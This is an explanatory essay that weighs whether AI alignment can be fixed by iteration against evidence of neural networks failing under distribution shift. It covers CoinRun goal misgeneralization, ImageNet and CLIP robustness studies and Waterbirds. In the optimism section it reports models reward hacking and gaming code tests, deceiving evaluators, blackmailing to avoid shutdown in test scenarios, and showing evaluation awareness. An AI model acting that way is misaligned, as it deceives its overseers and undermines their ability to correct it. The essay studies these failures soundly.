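# Persistent failures under distribution shift and the case for fixing AI by iteration

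## The case for fixing AI by iteration and the challenge to it

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on training data. Developers don't write the resulting rules by hand and can't simply read them from the weights, so they learn what a system does largely by testing it and watching it in use. Iterative fixing means testing or deploying a system, observing a failure, changing the training to repair it, checking the repair and repeating.

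Many people who are hopeful about AI safety expect iteration to work for alignment behaviour, the conduct that developers train for because it is safe or ethical, such as honesty and staying within permitted bounds. Critics point out that neural networks have a history of failing under distribution shift, when the data a system receives in use differs from its training data. Networks that do well on familiar (in-distribution) inputs have often failed on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones, and more than a decade of research has not solved this problem. The critics conclude that good behaviour in tests gives limited assurance about untested situations.

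The hopeful view gained ground around the start of 2026. An article from that time, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. (One chance in 20 of extinction is still a large risk, as Transformer notes.)

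### How the repair loop works

A detailed version of the loop appears in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from the company that makes the Claude models. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan covers early systems with roughly expert-level human abilities, and it has seven steps:

1. Developers start with a base model that has already learned from a large body of data.
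2. They fine-tune it (train it further) to be helpful, harmless and honest, using human preferences, preferences generated by other models, and rewards for good results.
3. At several points they audit the model with many methods in parallel. They examine its internal workings, for instance, and prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant.
4. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause.
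5. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again, using what they learned.
6. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain why the problem looks intractable.
7. They release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to step 4.

Much depends on step 4, because developers who don't understand the cause may only mask the first symptoms instead of treating it. In one example from Anthropic, partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model showed signs of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the work as intended) on coding tasks. Adjusting the fine-tuning only partly reduced the problem.

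The plan rests on the hypothesis that the loop will probably reach a point, after fairly few rounds, where warning signs stop appearing, and that a model that reaches this point is very likely aligned. The second part can fail even if the first holds. Each round discards the models that the audits catch and keeps the rest, so a long run of rounds may select for faults that the audits miss. Anthropic thinks it plausible that developers with a full set of well-built methods could repeat the loop thousands of times without making the tests much less reliable, but a handful of rounds could be too many if they have only two or three methods and some bad luck. According to the essay, both parts of the hypothesis will probably also weaken for systems that reason far better than people do.

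### The optimistic argument

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made the case for optimism in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that it "increasingly looks solvable". His reasoning comes down to this:

1. Failures show up early, while developers can still correct them.
2. Simple interventions are very effective at removing them.
3. Models change gradually from one version to the next, so safeguards can keep pace.
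4. Therefore developers who keep doing the work can probably keep AI systems aligned, at least up to the point where those systems can take over alignment research.

To support the first premise, Leike lists problems in models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the tests for its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and in test scenarios most such models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. In early 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo about these problems, but he says the memo "didn't age well".

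The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from automated auditing, in which one AI model sets up a scenario and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test, and another model judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on this measure than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. To reduce harmful conduct by models acting as agents, Leike's team added some example data, some reinforcement-learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. The measured rate of such conduct then fell to "essentially 0" and stayed there.

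That is a striking result for so little effort, though Leike calls the audits very imperfect. One worry is evaluation awareness, a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. His team found and removed a dataset that caused much of it in Opus 4.5, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. He infers that evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. A second worry is that the audit scenarios may closely resemble the examples in the repair data. If they do, a score near zero could reflect a repair that works only in similar scenarios, and the essay does not establish whether it works more broadly.

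Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, supports the third premise by arguing that no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly from one to the next. Developers can therefore fail many times and learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, fears that there will not be enough time to iterate before the first critical try, the first time people could not survive an AI system's failure and correct it.

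Even Leike limits the argument. He writes that researchers still work "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what current models produce. Once they cannot, improving a model would resemble raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust, a problem he calls unsolved. He proposes building an automated researcher about as good as a human one, which people could still check, and having it work on the harder problem.

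### The challenge

The critics' argument uses a different body of evidence:

1. Researchers noticed early that neural networks take shortcuts and fail when conditions change.
2. They studied the problem in the open for years and proposed many remedies.
3. Networks still take shortcuts and still fail in this way.
4. Therefore a failure can be visible, and many capable people can work on it, without anyone repairing it.
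5. Alignment behaviour comes from the same kind of training, so it may fail out-of-distribution too.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but is not the intended rule, so it fails when conditions change. It relies on a misleading cue, which papers call a spurious feature. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two medical examples. One classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and a pneumonia detector had picked up on which hospital took the X-ray.

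A book on distribution shift, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, came out in 2009. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed cases from computer vision, language processing, game-playing agents and research on fairness. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, counted dozens of algorithms for out-of-distribution generalisation and judged that none eliminated the problem. They cite a 2020 comparison in which, on image data, such methods hardly beat ordinary training.

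This challenges Leike's second premise most strongly. It relies on the first, since the critics' complaint is that everyone could see these failures. But step 4 rules out only a guarantee of repair, and Leike claims only a good chance. Efforts to fix these failures have also made some progress. For example, training on image collections from across the web brought large gains on unfamiliar photographs.

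Step 5 is the most open to dispute. Most of the shortcut evidence comes from classifiers and small game-playing agents, whereas a language model learns a great deal about human values from human text before alignment training starts. Garriga-Alonso gives this as a reason for hope. On the other side, Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They suggest that its training contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended rule did. But the example is unclear, because the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such advice.

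### Why training produces shortcuts

Training data is usually consistent with more than one rule. Shah and colleagues show this with an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It scores each flight by weighing price, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. The user, Alice, dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In one training example, she chooses a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, so the first scores highest. It also scores highest under the weights +1, −5 and +2, which describe somebody who likes expensive night flights and give scores of 9, 1 and 3. Both sets of weights also fit the paper's other training example. An assistant that learned the second set would therefore match Alice's choices in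 training but could choose wrongly between two non-stop flights.

Which of the candidate rules a network learns depends on the training algorithm, which strongly favors simple rules. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small case. Every input is a list of *d* entries, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a function known as exclusive-or, or XOR. The network has to combine these two entries because neither one alone helps predict the label. The third entry is the misleading cue, which equals the label in most training examples and contradicts it in a small share λ. The other entries are noise.

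The proof follows a two-layer network through training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly nudges the weights to reduce the error on a batch of examples. At first, the weights for the cue and the weights for XOR can both multiply at a similar rate, but the cue weights become much larger because their initial push is greater by a factor of about the square root of *d*. The network soon classifies the typical examples correctly and by a wide margin. Those examples then produce almost no error to drive further learning, so the XOR weights stall. As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees, even after training on enough data to learn XOR if the cue were absent.

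The theorem assumes a nearly perfect cue, with λ shrinking towards zero as *d* grows, and it concerns a far smaller network than any in commercial use. The outcome improves when the data contain more exceptions. In simulations with 100 entries, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the network could eventually learn XOR and classify both kinds of example well, though part of it kept using the cue. They also derive how fast the XOR weight catches up in a simplified model of a single neuron. The rate is 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). Exceptions drive this learning, so it is slow when they are rare, with a rate of about 0.09 when 1% of examples are exceptions, compared with 0.40 when 10% are.

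### CoinRun

The best-known example of an agent learning a shortcut comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program can generate any number of different levels, and agents that train on enough of them play new ones almost perfectly.

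So the levels varied in nearly everything except the position of the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over pits with skill, and they generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The paper's name for this is goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout. "Get the coin" and "go right" had simply earned the same reward on every training level. (Talk of goals here describes behaviour; it does not require that the network contain anything like a desire.)

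Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment over 50,000 levels with a moved coin, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence of partial success, because a script that only ever moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, often because the coin lay in its path. The remaining 3.63 points plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. These rates differ from those in the original paper, which used another baseline. As another check, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed.

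The agent's behavior could have been explained by either "go right" or "go to the end wall". To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued right every time, which supported "go right". But the part of the same network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one training run had produced two different shortcuts in the same agent.

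Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. When Shah's team trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, it went for coins anywhere in the level. The repair worked well beyond the examples that produced it, so the optimists can fairly cite it as evidence.

Correcting the agent's goal was harder in other games. Langosco and colleagues varied a maze game in which the cheese always lay in the top right corner, letting it appear in progressively larger regions around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured the share of revealing levels that ordinary training needed in three maze games. Revealing levels are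 those on which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour. The share needed was about 1% in one game and about 10% in the other two.

They also proved that a small share of revealing levels in training may not be enough. If every level gives a reward between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is revealing, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each revealing level and nothing on the rest. Its average loss is therefore at most α. If training accepts any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept this agent. The same agent can then do very badly in use, where revealing levels may be common.

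The proposed remedy is to have an adversary search for training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that comes within ε of that score against such an adversary comes within ε on any mix of levels in the game. This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce, and it assumes a correct reward on each. In the experiments, the strongest version worked even with one revealing level in 100,000, but it relied on a solver that calculated the best possible score exactly.

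Armstrong and colleagues tried to retrain the agent without using rewards from levels where the coin had been moved. Their proprietary algorithm compared unlabelled images from 50 such levels with the training data and produced two guesses at what earned the reward. A person picked the right one. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, a clear improvement, but it still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of them.

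The people who made all these repairs already knew that they needed to vary the coin's position. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating every kind of variation that will matter. Their example is a scheduling assistant that learned before 2020 to book Alice's meetings with friends in restaurants. Its training data would have included no meetings scheduled during a pandemic.

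### Four tests of a repair

CoinRun partly supports each side, and which side it favours depends on what the repair is expected to achieve. Four questions distinguish the possibilities.

1. Is the observed failure gone? This needs a baseline as well as a success rate, since an agent that had learned nothing about coins still collected them in 59% of levels.

2. Do held-out failures fall? A held-out failure is one of the same kind as the failure under repair that the developers did not use in designing the repair. A narrow repair removes the observed failure and leaves held-out ones in place; a general repair reduces those too. Training with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level was general with respect to the coin's position. Whether it would also help an agent that had latched on to the coin's colour is a separate question, and the experiment did not address it.

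3. What did the repair cost elsewhere? An agent might stop missing coins and start falling into pits, which is why it helps that Langosco and colleagues also tracked how often their agents died or got stuck on ordinary levels. A remedy can backfire outright. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one of the adversarial methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested did worse than ordinary training, because it misjudged the best possible score.

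4. How long did it take? The answer depends on how broadly one defines the failure. For the moved coin it took no time at all, since the 2021 paper that reported the failure also reported that moving 2% of the coins in training greatly reduced it. For goal misgeneralization in general the clock is still running: four years later Abdel Sadek and colleagues described its prevention as a "critical, open problem".

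## Image classifiers on new photographs

Image classification is a harder test of iterative fixing than CoinRun, because nobody can fully list the ways two collections of photographs differ. The people who repaired the CoinRun agents knew what had changed between training and testing because they had moved the coin themselves. Image classification also has a long public record of scores.

Most of the scores come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as drake, rocking chair and payphone. Its usual training set has about 1.28 million labelled images. Accuracy is the share of images in a separate test set that a classifier labels correctly on its first guess. By 2019 the best networks had passed human accuracy on this test by some measures.

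### A second test set from the same recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether classifiers would match those scores on new images of the same kind. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as the original team had, and gave them the original instructions for checking labels. The resulting set of 10,000 images became known as ImageNetV2.

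Every model did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When any of a model's top five guesses could count as correct, the best model lost 6 points, which had taken the field about five years to gain.

For almost a decade researchers had compared models by their scores on the old test set, so the models might have become fitted to its particular images. If so, the newest models should have suffered most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. Recht's team found the reverse. The models kept almost the same ranking, and their accuracies lay close to a straight line:

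new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Because the slope is above 1, each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one, so the progress on ImageNet carried over to the new photographs. Chance can't explain the drop, since it would move a score on 10,000 images by only about a point.

The remaining explanation was the images themselves. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models recovered their old scores almost exactly. The new set was apparently a little harder, though they had tried to avoid that.

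Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the accuracy drop to a problem in the replication. Selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows a given class, can be used to estimate how clear the image is. But an estimate from a small group of workers is noisy, and some images are selected partly by luck. Two sets can therefore match on the estimate and still differ in how clear their images are. After measuring again and correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

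So most of the 12-point drop may reveal little about how networks handle new conditions. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people scored about equally well on the two sets, so whatever made the new images harder for networks made little difference to people. The two results are not easy to reconcile, and the stronger evidence of failure comes from test sets where the conditions clearly changed.

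### Harder test sets

Researchers use four of these alongside ImageNetV2:

- **ObjectNet** shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, rotated and seen from unusual viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-A** consists of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used network, got wrong. It covers 200 classes.
- **ImageNet-R** contains renditions of 200 classes, such as paintings and sculptures.
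- **ImageNet-Sketch** contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.

The losses were much larger here. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) averaged results over these five sets and two made from video frames. ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, made five times as many mistakes on these seven sets as on ImageNet.

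ImageNet-A turned out to be easier than it looked. Taori and colleagues found that for models better than ResNet-50, each further percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They compare this with Swag, a test of common sense in language that was also filtered to be hard for existing models. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

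If developers who fix models iteratively collect the current model's mistakes and the next model makes none of them, those mistakes may have been peculiar to the old model. Progress was much slower on the other sets, whose makers did not choose images by whether one network failed on them.

### Effective robustness

The robustness gap is a model's accuracy on the original test set minus its accuracy on a shifted one. Its weakness as a measure of repair is that it can grow even when accuracy on the shifted set improves. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, a gap of 5 points. The second scores 90% and 76%, a gap of 14 points.

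To separate the two qualities, Taori's team looked at 78 ordinary models, trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. Their accuracies on the original and shifted tests fell near a line once both axes used the logit scale, where an accuracy x becomes ln(x/(1 − x)). This scale stretches out the extremes, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. The line gives β, the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given original accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that:

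ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(original accuracy of f)

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted such a line to average accuracy over ImageNetV2 and the four harder sets. It has a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. For a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, the sum goes as follows:

1. The logit of 0.75 is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.099.
2. The line turns this into 0.76 × 1.099 − 1.49 = −0.655.
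3. Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^0.655) = 0.34.

So an ordinary model that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 34% on the shifted sets. One version of CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, scored 72% on them, so its effective robustness was about 38 points. The table shows the same calculation for other models Crabbé's team measured.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Raw gap | Line predicts | ρ |
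|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 70% | 30% | 40 | 30% | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 80% | 41% | 39 | 39% | 2 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), no ImageNet training | 75% | 72% | 3 | 34% | 38 |
| The same CLIP model after training on ImageNet | 85% | 67% | 18 | 46% | 21 |

(The gap of 3 points for CLIP may be flattering. Three of the five shifted sets cover only 113 or 200 classes, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong than ImageNet's 1,000.)

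The networks in the first two rows both lie on the line, with the second higher up. The second is better on everything, including unfamiliar images, but the gap between its ImageNet score and its score on the shifted sets is barely different from the first network's. Along this line, the gap stays near 40 points for most of the way and closes only as ImageNet scores approach 100%. A model with an ImageNet score of 90% would score 54% on the shifted sets, and one with 99% would score 88%. The highest ImageNet score among the models Taori's team collected was 88.3%. CLIP, in contrast, does not fall on the line.

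A technique can raise a model above the line that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, yet still lower its shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning their accuracy was that far above the line. But among the ResNet-50 versions, shifted accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than without that training.

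The full study covered 204 models, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques did nothing for natural changes in photographs, even when they worked against artificial noise and blur. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several test sets at once, and it did not help reliably. On ImageNetV2, networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5 points of effective robustness. One network trained on a Google collection of 300 million images gained 1.1 points, and another lost 0.2. Gains on ImageNet-R were far larger, at up to 29 points, but also uneven. Taori's team concluded that even 1,000 times more data was "far from closing the accuracy gaps" and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

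### CLIP

The model that changed these results a year later was trained differently, but its main novelty was the source of its images. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. They trained two networks together, one to turn each image into a list of numbers and the other to do the same with each text. Training processed 32,768 pairs at a time, adjusting the networks so that each image's numbers moved closer to those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions.

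A model of this kind can classify photographs without further training, which is called "zero-shot" classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a payphone", and the model picks the caption closest to the image. Used this way, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled examples. Across the seven shifted sets, the CLIP models cut the robustness gap by up to 75%.

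Radford's team suspected that ordinary classifiers had learned patterns that hold only within ImageNet, which a model never trained on ImageNet could not exploit. To test this, they left CLIP's image network unchanged and fitted a simple classifier on top of it, using the ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had recently taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the near-copy of the original test, and fell on all four harder sets, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R).

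The model therefore improved greatly on familiar images but, on average, not at all on unfamiliar ones. The extra training may have taught shortcuts, which would explain this result, although Radford's team said they had no confident explanation. The last row of the table above shows a similar effect when developers retrain the whole network. The model stays well above the line, so some of the repair remains, but later training for a narrower purpose has undone a good part of it.

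High effective robustness also doesn't always make CLIP the best choice for someone who wants the fewest mistakes on unusual photographs. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared two CLIP models that scored 66% and 67% on ImageNet with two conventionally trained models that scored 85.5%. The conventional models lost more accuracy on the shifted sets but were still more accurate on most of them, while the CLIP models did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. These CLIP models were trained on a fairly small web collection, and CLIP models trained on larger collections do better.

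### Why CLIP did better

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so its success did not show which differences mattered. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022): the amount of data, its source, the use of language in training, the use of written captions at test time, and the training objective.

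The first experiment paired 463,622 ImageNet images with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. One set of models learned to match these images with their texts, as CLIP does, and another learned to predict the usual class labels. Both kinds of model fell near the same line and neither came close to CLIP's robustness, so learning from language did not help when the images stayed the same.

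The second experiment kept the web images but discarded most of the caption text. It used about 15 million captioned Flickr images from the YFCC collection. A network trained first on the images alone, then on class labels that a program had assigned by searching the captions for class names. The search produced labels for only 11% of the images. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same images with their full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, so the robustness came from the images rather than the captions.

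Changing the captions used at test time or the training objective made no useful difference either. More data of the same kind makes a classifier more accurate but not more robust. Taori and colleagues had already trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of it, and found that smaller fractions lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, found something similar using artificially generated images, which let them control how much the test images differed from the training images. Doubling the training set hardly changed how fast a network's accuracy fell as that difference grew, even when a person could barely see it. Their images were at most 64 pixels across, but the result agrees with the others.

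*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether combining sources of training images makes a model more robust, using six collections from the web. No collection was best on every test. Images from Shutterstock, a seller of stock pictures, gave the best results on sketches, while images from the discussion site Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. Models trained on a mixture of two sources had robustness between those of models trained on either source alone, even when the mixture contained twice as much data. Training on every available source may therefore make a model less robust than training only on the best source for a given test.

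These results make sense if each source helps a network with the kinds of image it contains. A stock-picture seller, for example, presumably has plenty of illustrations. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that variety itself teaches a network to generalise.

### Generalisation or familiarity

Earlier classifiers trained almost entirely on photographs, so drawings were out-of-distribution for them. The web has many drawings, and a model trained on millions of them may recognise a sketch of a duck because sketches are familiar. This is different from working out what a sketch shows after seeing only photographs.

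Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguished between the two possibilities. They labelled by hand 19,000 images from LAION, an open web collection that researchers use to reproduce CLIP, then trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They found that at least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

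They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 57 million images and tested them on the standard test sets with images of the wrong kind removed.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

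Without drawings in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings. The same pattern appeared at every training set size tried, from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would have solved the problem. An earlier study had removed web images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well. That result did not rule out familiarity with the style, because about 11 million renditions remained in the training set. CLIP could do well without training on the test images or anything close to them, as long as it had trained on plenty of others in the same style.

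Mayilvahanan's team describe CLIP's apparent generalisation as an illusion. That is mostly fair for drawings, but their results show that some of what a network learns from photographs evidently applies to drawings too. A score of 17.8% is far above guessing. And when they added renditions to a set of photographs, models that had started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score.

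The model trained only on photographs also kept CLIP's full effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2. It may have generalised to unfamiliar kinds of photographs, or it may have seen similar ones in training, since 57 million web photographs will include many odd angles and cluttered backgrounds. A fair test would remove such photographs from the training data, as the researchers did with drawings, but odd angles are much harder to define.

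Another problem is that effective robustness treats ImageNet as the familiar test for every model. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet score may understate its accuracy on data like its own training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single familiar test with several, chosen to cover the training data of all the models being compared. Scores on these tests usually predicted accuracy on the shifted sets better than ImageNet scores alone, including for CLIP. According to Crabbé and colleagues, when Shi's team added YFCC as a second familiar test, no model was significantly more robust than the rest.

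CLIP's 38 points of effective robustness therefore depend partly on the reference point used to measure them. CLIP did classify 72% of the shifted images correctly, while an ordinary model with the same ImageNet score would have classified about a third correctly. But the correction undermines the idea that CLIP had acquired a general resistance to distribution shift.

### Whether slow narrowing counts as a fix

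People often describe this history as slow but steady progress, but progress of that kind can require a very large amount of data. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in training data cut the gap by a quarter. Shrinking a gap of 12 points to 3 would take about 4.82 such increases (12 × 0.75^4.82 ≈ 3), or about 66,000 times as much data. Starting from ImageNet's 1.28 million images, a developer would need some 84 billion. LAION-5B, one of the largest open collections, has 5 billion, selected from a web crawl that Nguyen and colleagues put at about 50 billion.

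CLIP seemed to improve at close to the assumed rate. Its 400 million images amount to two and a half tenfold increases over ImageNet, and Fang and colleagues report that its accuracy dropped by 6 points on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models dropped by 12. But Google's 300 million images, nearly as many, had reduced the expected drop on the same test only from 8.6 points to 7.5, even for the network that benefited most. At that rate, going from 12 points to 3 would take an absurd amount of data, about 24 tenfold increases. The gap hardly moved for years and then fell sharply when one team changed the source of the data, rather than shrinking steadily with quantity, so the past trend is a poor guide to when it will next fall.

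The case for calling this a fix is that users care about the number of mistakes. Recht's team also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The oldest method they tried was 12.5 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original test set, and the best network was 2.9 points less accurate. That narrowing is almost the same as the fall from 12 to 3 in the calculation above, and it came from ordinary progress with no change in the source of the data. Although a gap between the two test sets remained, the error rate on the new images fell by five-sixths, from 26.9% to 4.5%.

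CLIP's improvement was also broad, covering several kinds of shifted image, even though OpenAI did not design its image collection around the failures in these test sets. It gathered the images with half a million search terms, drawn largely from Wikipedia. This history of repairs calls for judging a repair by whether held-out failures fall, and by that standard this one looks general. It also came only two years after Recht's replication. Larger models may even be learning better rules, not just more of them. Vishniakov and colleagues cite a network with 22 billion parameters that classified objects by shape in 87% of cases where shape and surface texture pointed to different classes. That is close to how people behave, whereas older networks relied heavily on texture.

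People who deny that iteration is a fix can cite the same CIFAR-10 figures. The best network misclassified 1.6% of images on the old test, and its error rate nearly tripled on the new images. The oldest method's error rate slightly less than doubled. The relative increase in errors therefore grew as the models improved. A developer who estimated the risk of failure from the old test would have underestimated it by a larger factor with the best model than with the worst, even though the worst model failed far more often.

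Their stronger argument is that the web collection fixed CLIP's failures on drawings because it contained drawings. When researchers took the drawings out, most of the failure returned. So the fix worked across the tests people had thought to build, but it did not extend much beyond what the training data covered. That is good enough if the data can cover every kind of situation that matters, but much less reassuring for kinds that nobody has recorded, like the pandemic that Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant could not have learned about.

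I find it hard to call this either a narrow repair or a fully general one.

Broader training data reduced failures that nobody had targeted, which a narrow repair would not do, but it helped less with image styles missing from that data. How much that matters depends on how serious a single mistake is. If a photo library mislabels three more pictures in a hundred, its owner can correct them, but the same increase would be unacceptable in a system where one mistake could not be undone.

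Some of this pattern carries over to language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 snapshots of language models at different stages of training to compare prediction error on general text with error on separate tests of knowledge and reasoning. Changing the training data shifted the relation between the two substantially, while changing model size had little or no effect on it and even switching to a very different architecture had a limited effect. Larger models did better on both kinds of text, much as better classifiers move up the line. The study measured how well models predict correct answers and did not look at honesty or other alignment behaviour. If the same holds for alignment, developers who want models to behave well in unfamiliar situations will have to rely on the choice of training data, not on larger models.

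## Misleading cues that researchers have identified

Image classifiers should be easier to repair when researchers know exactly which cue misleads them. Researchers can study this case by planting a cue in the training data. Two repairs work well for planted cues, but they are less reliable when the data contain a second cue or the network is used in a new setting.

### Waterbirds

The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures introduced by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. A classifier has to decide whether each picture shows a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The researchers cut the birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using oceans and lakes for water and two kinds of forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of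 the landbirds on land. The 4,795 training pictures therefore form four groups of very different sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignored the birds and went by the background alone would be right on 95% of these pictures.

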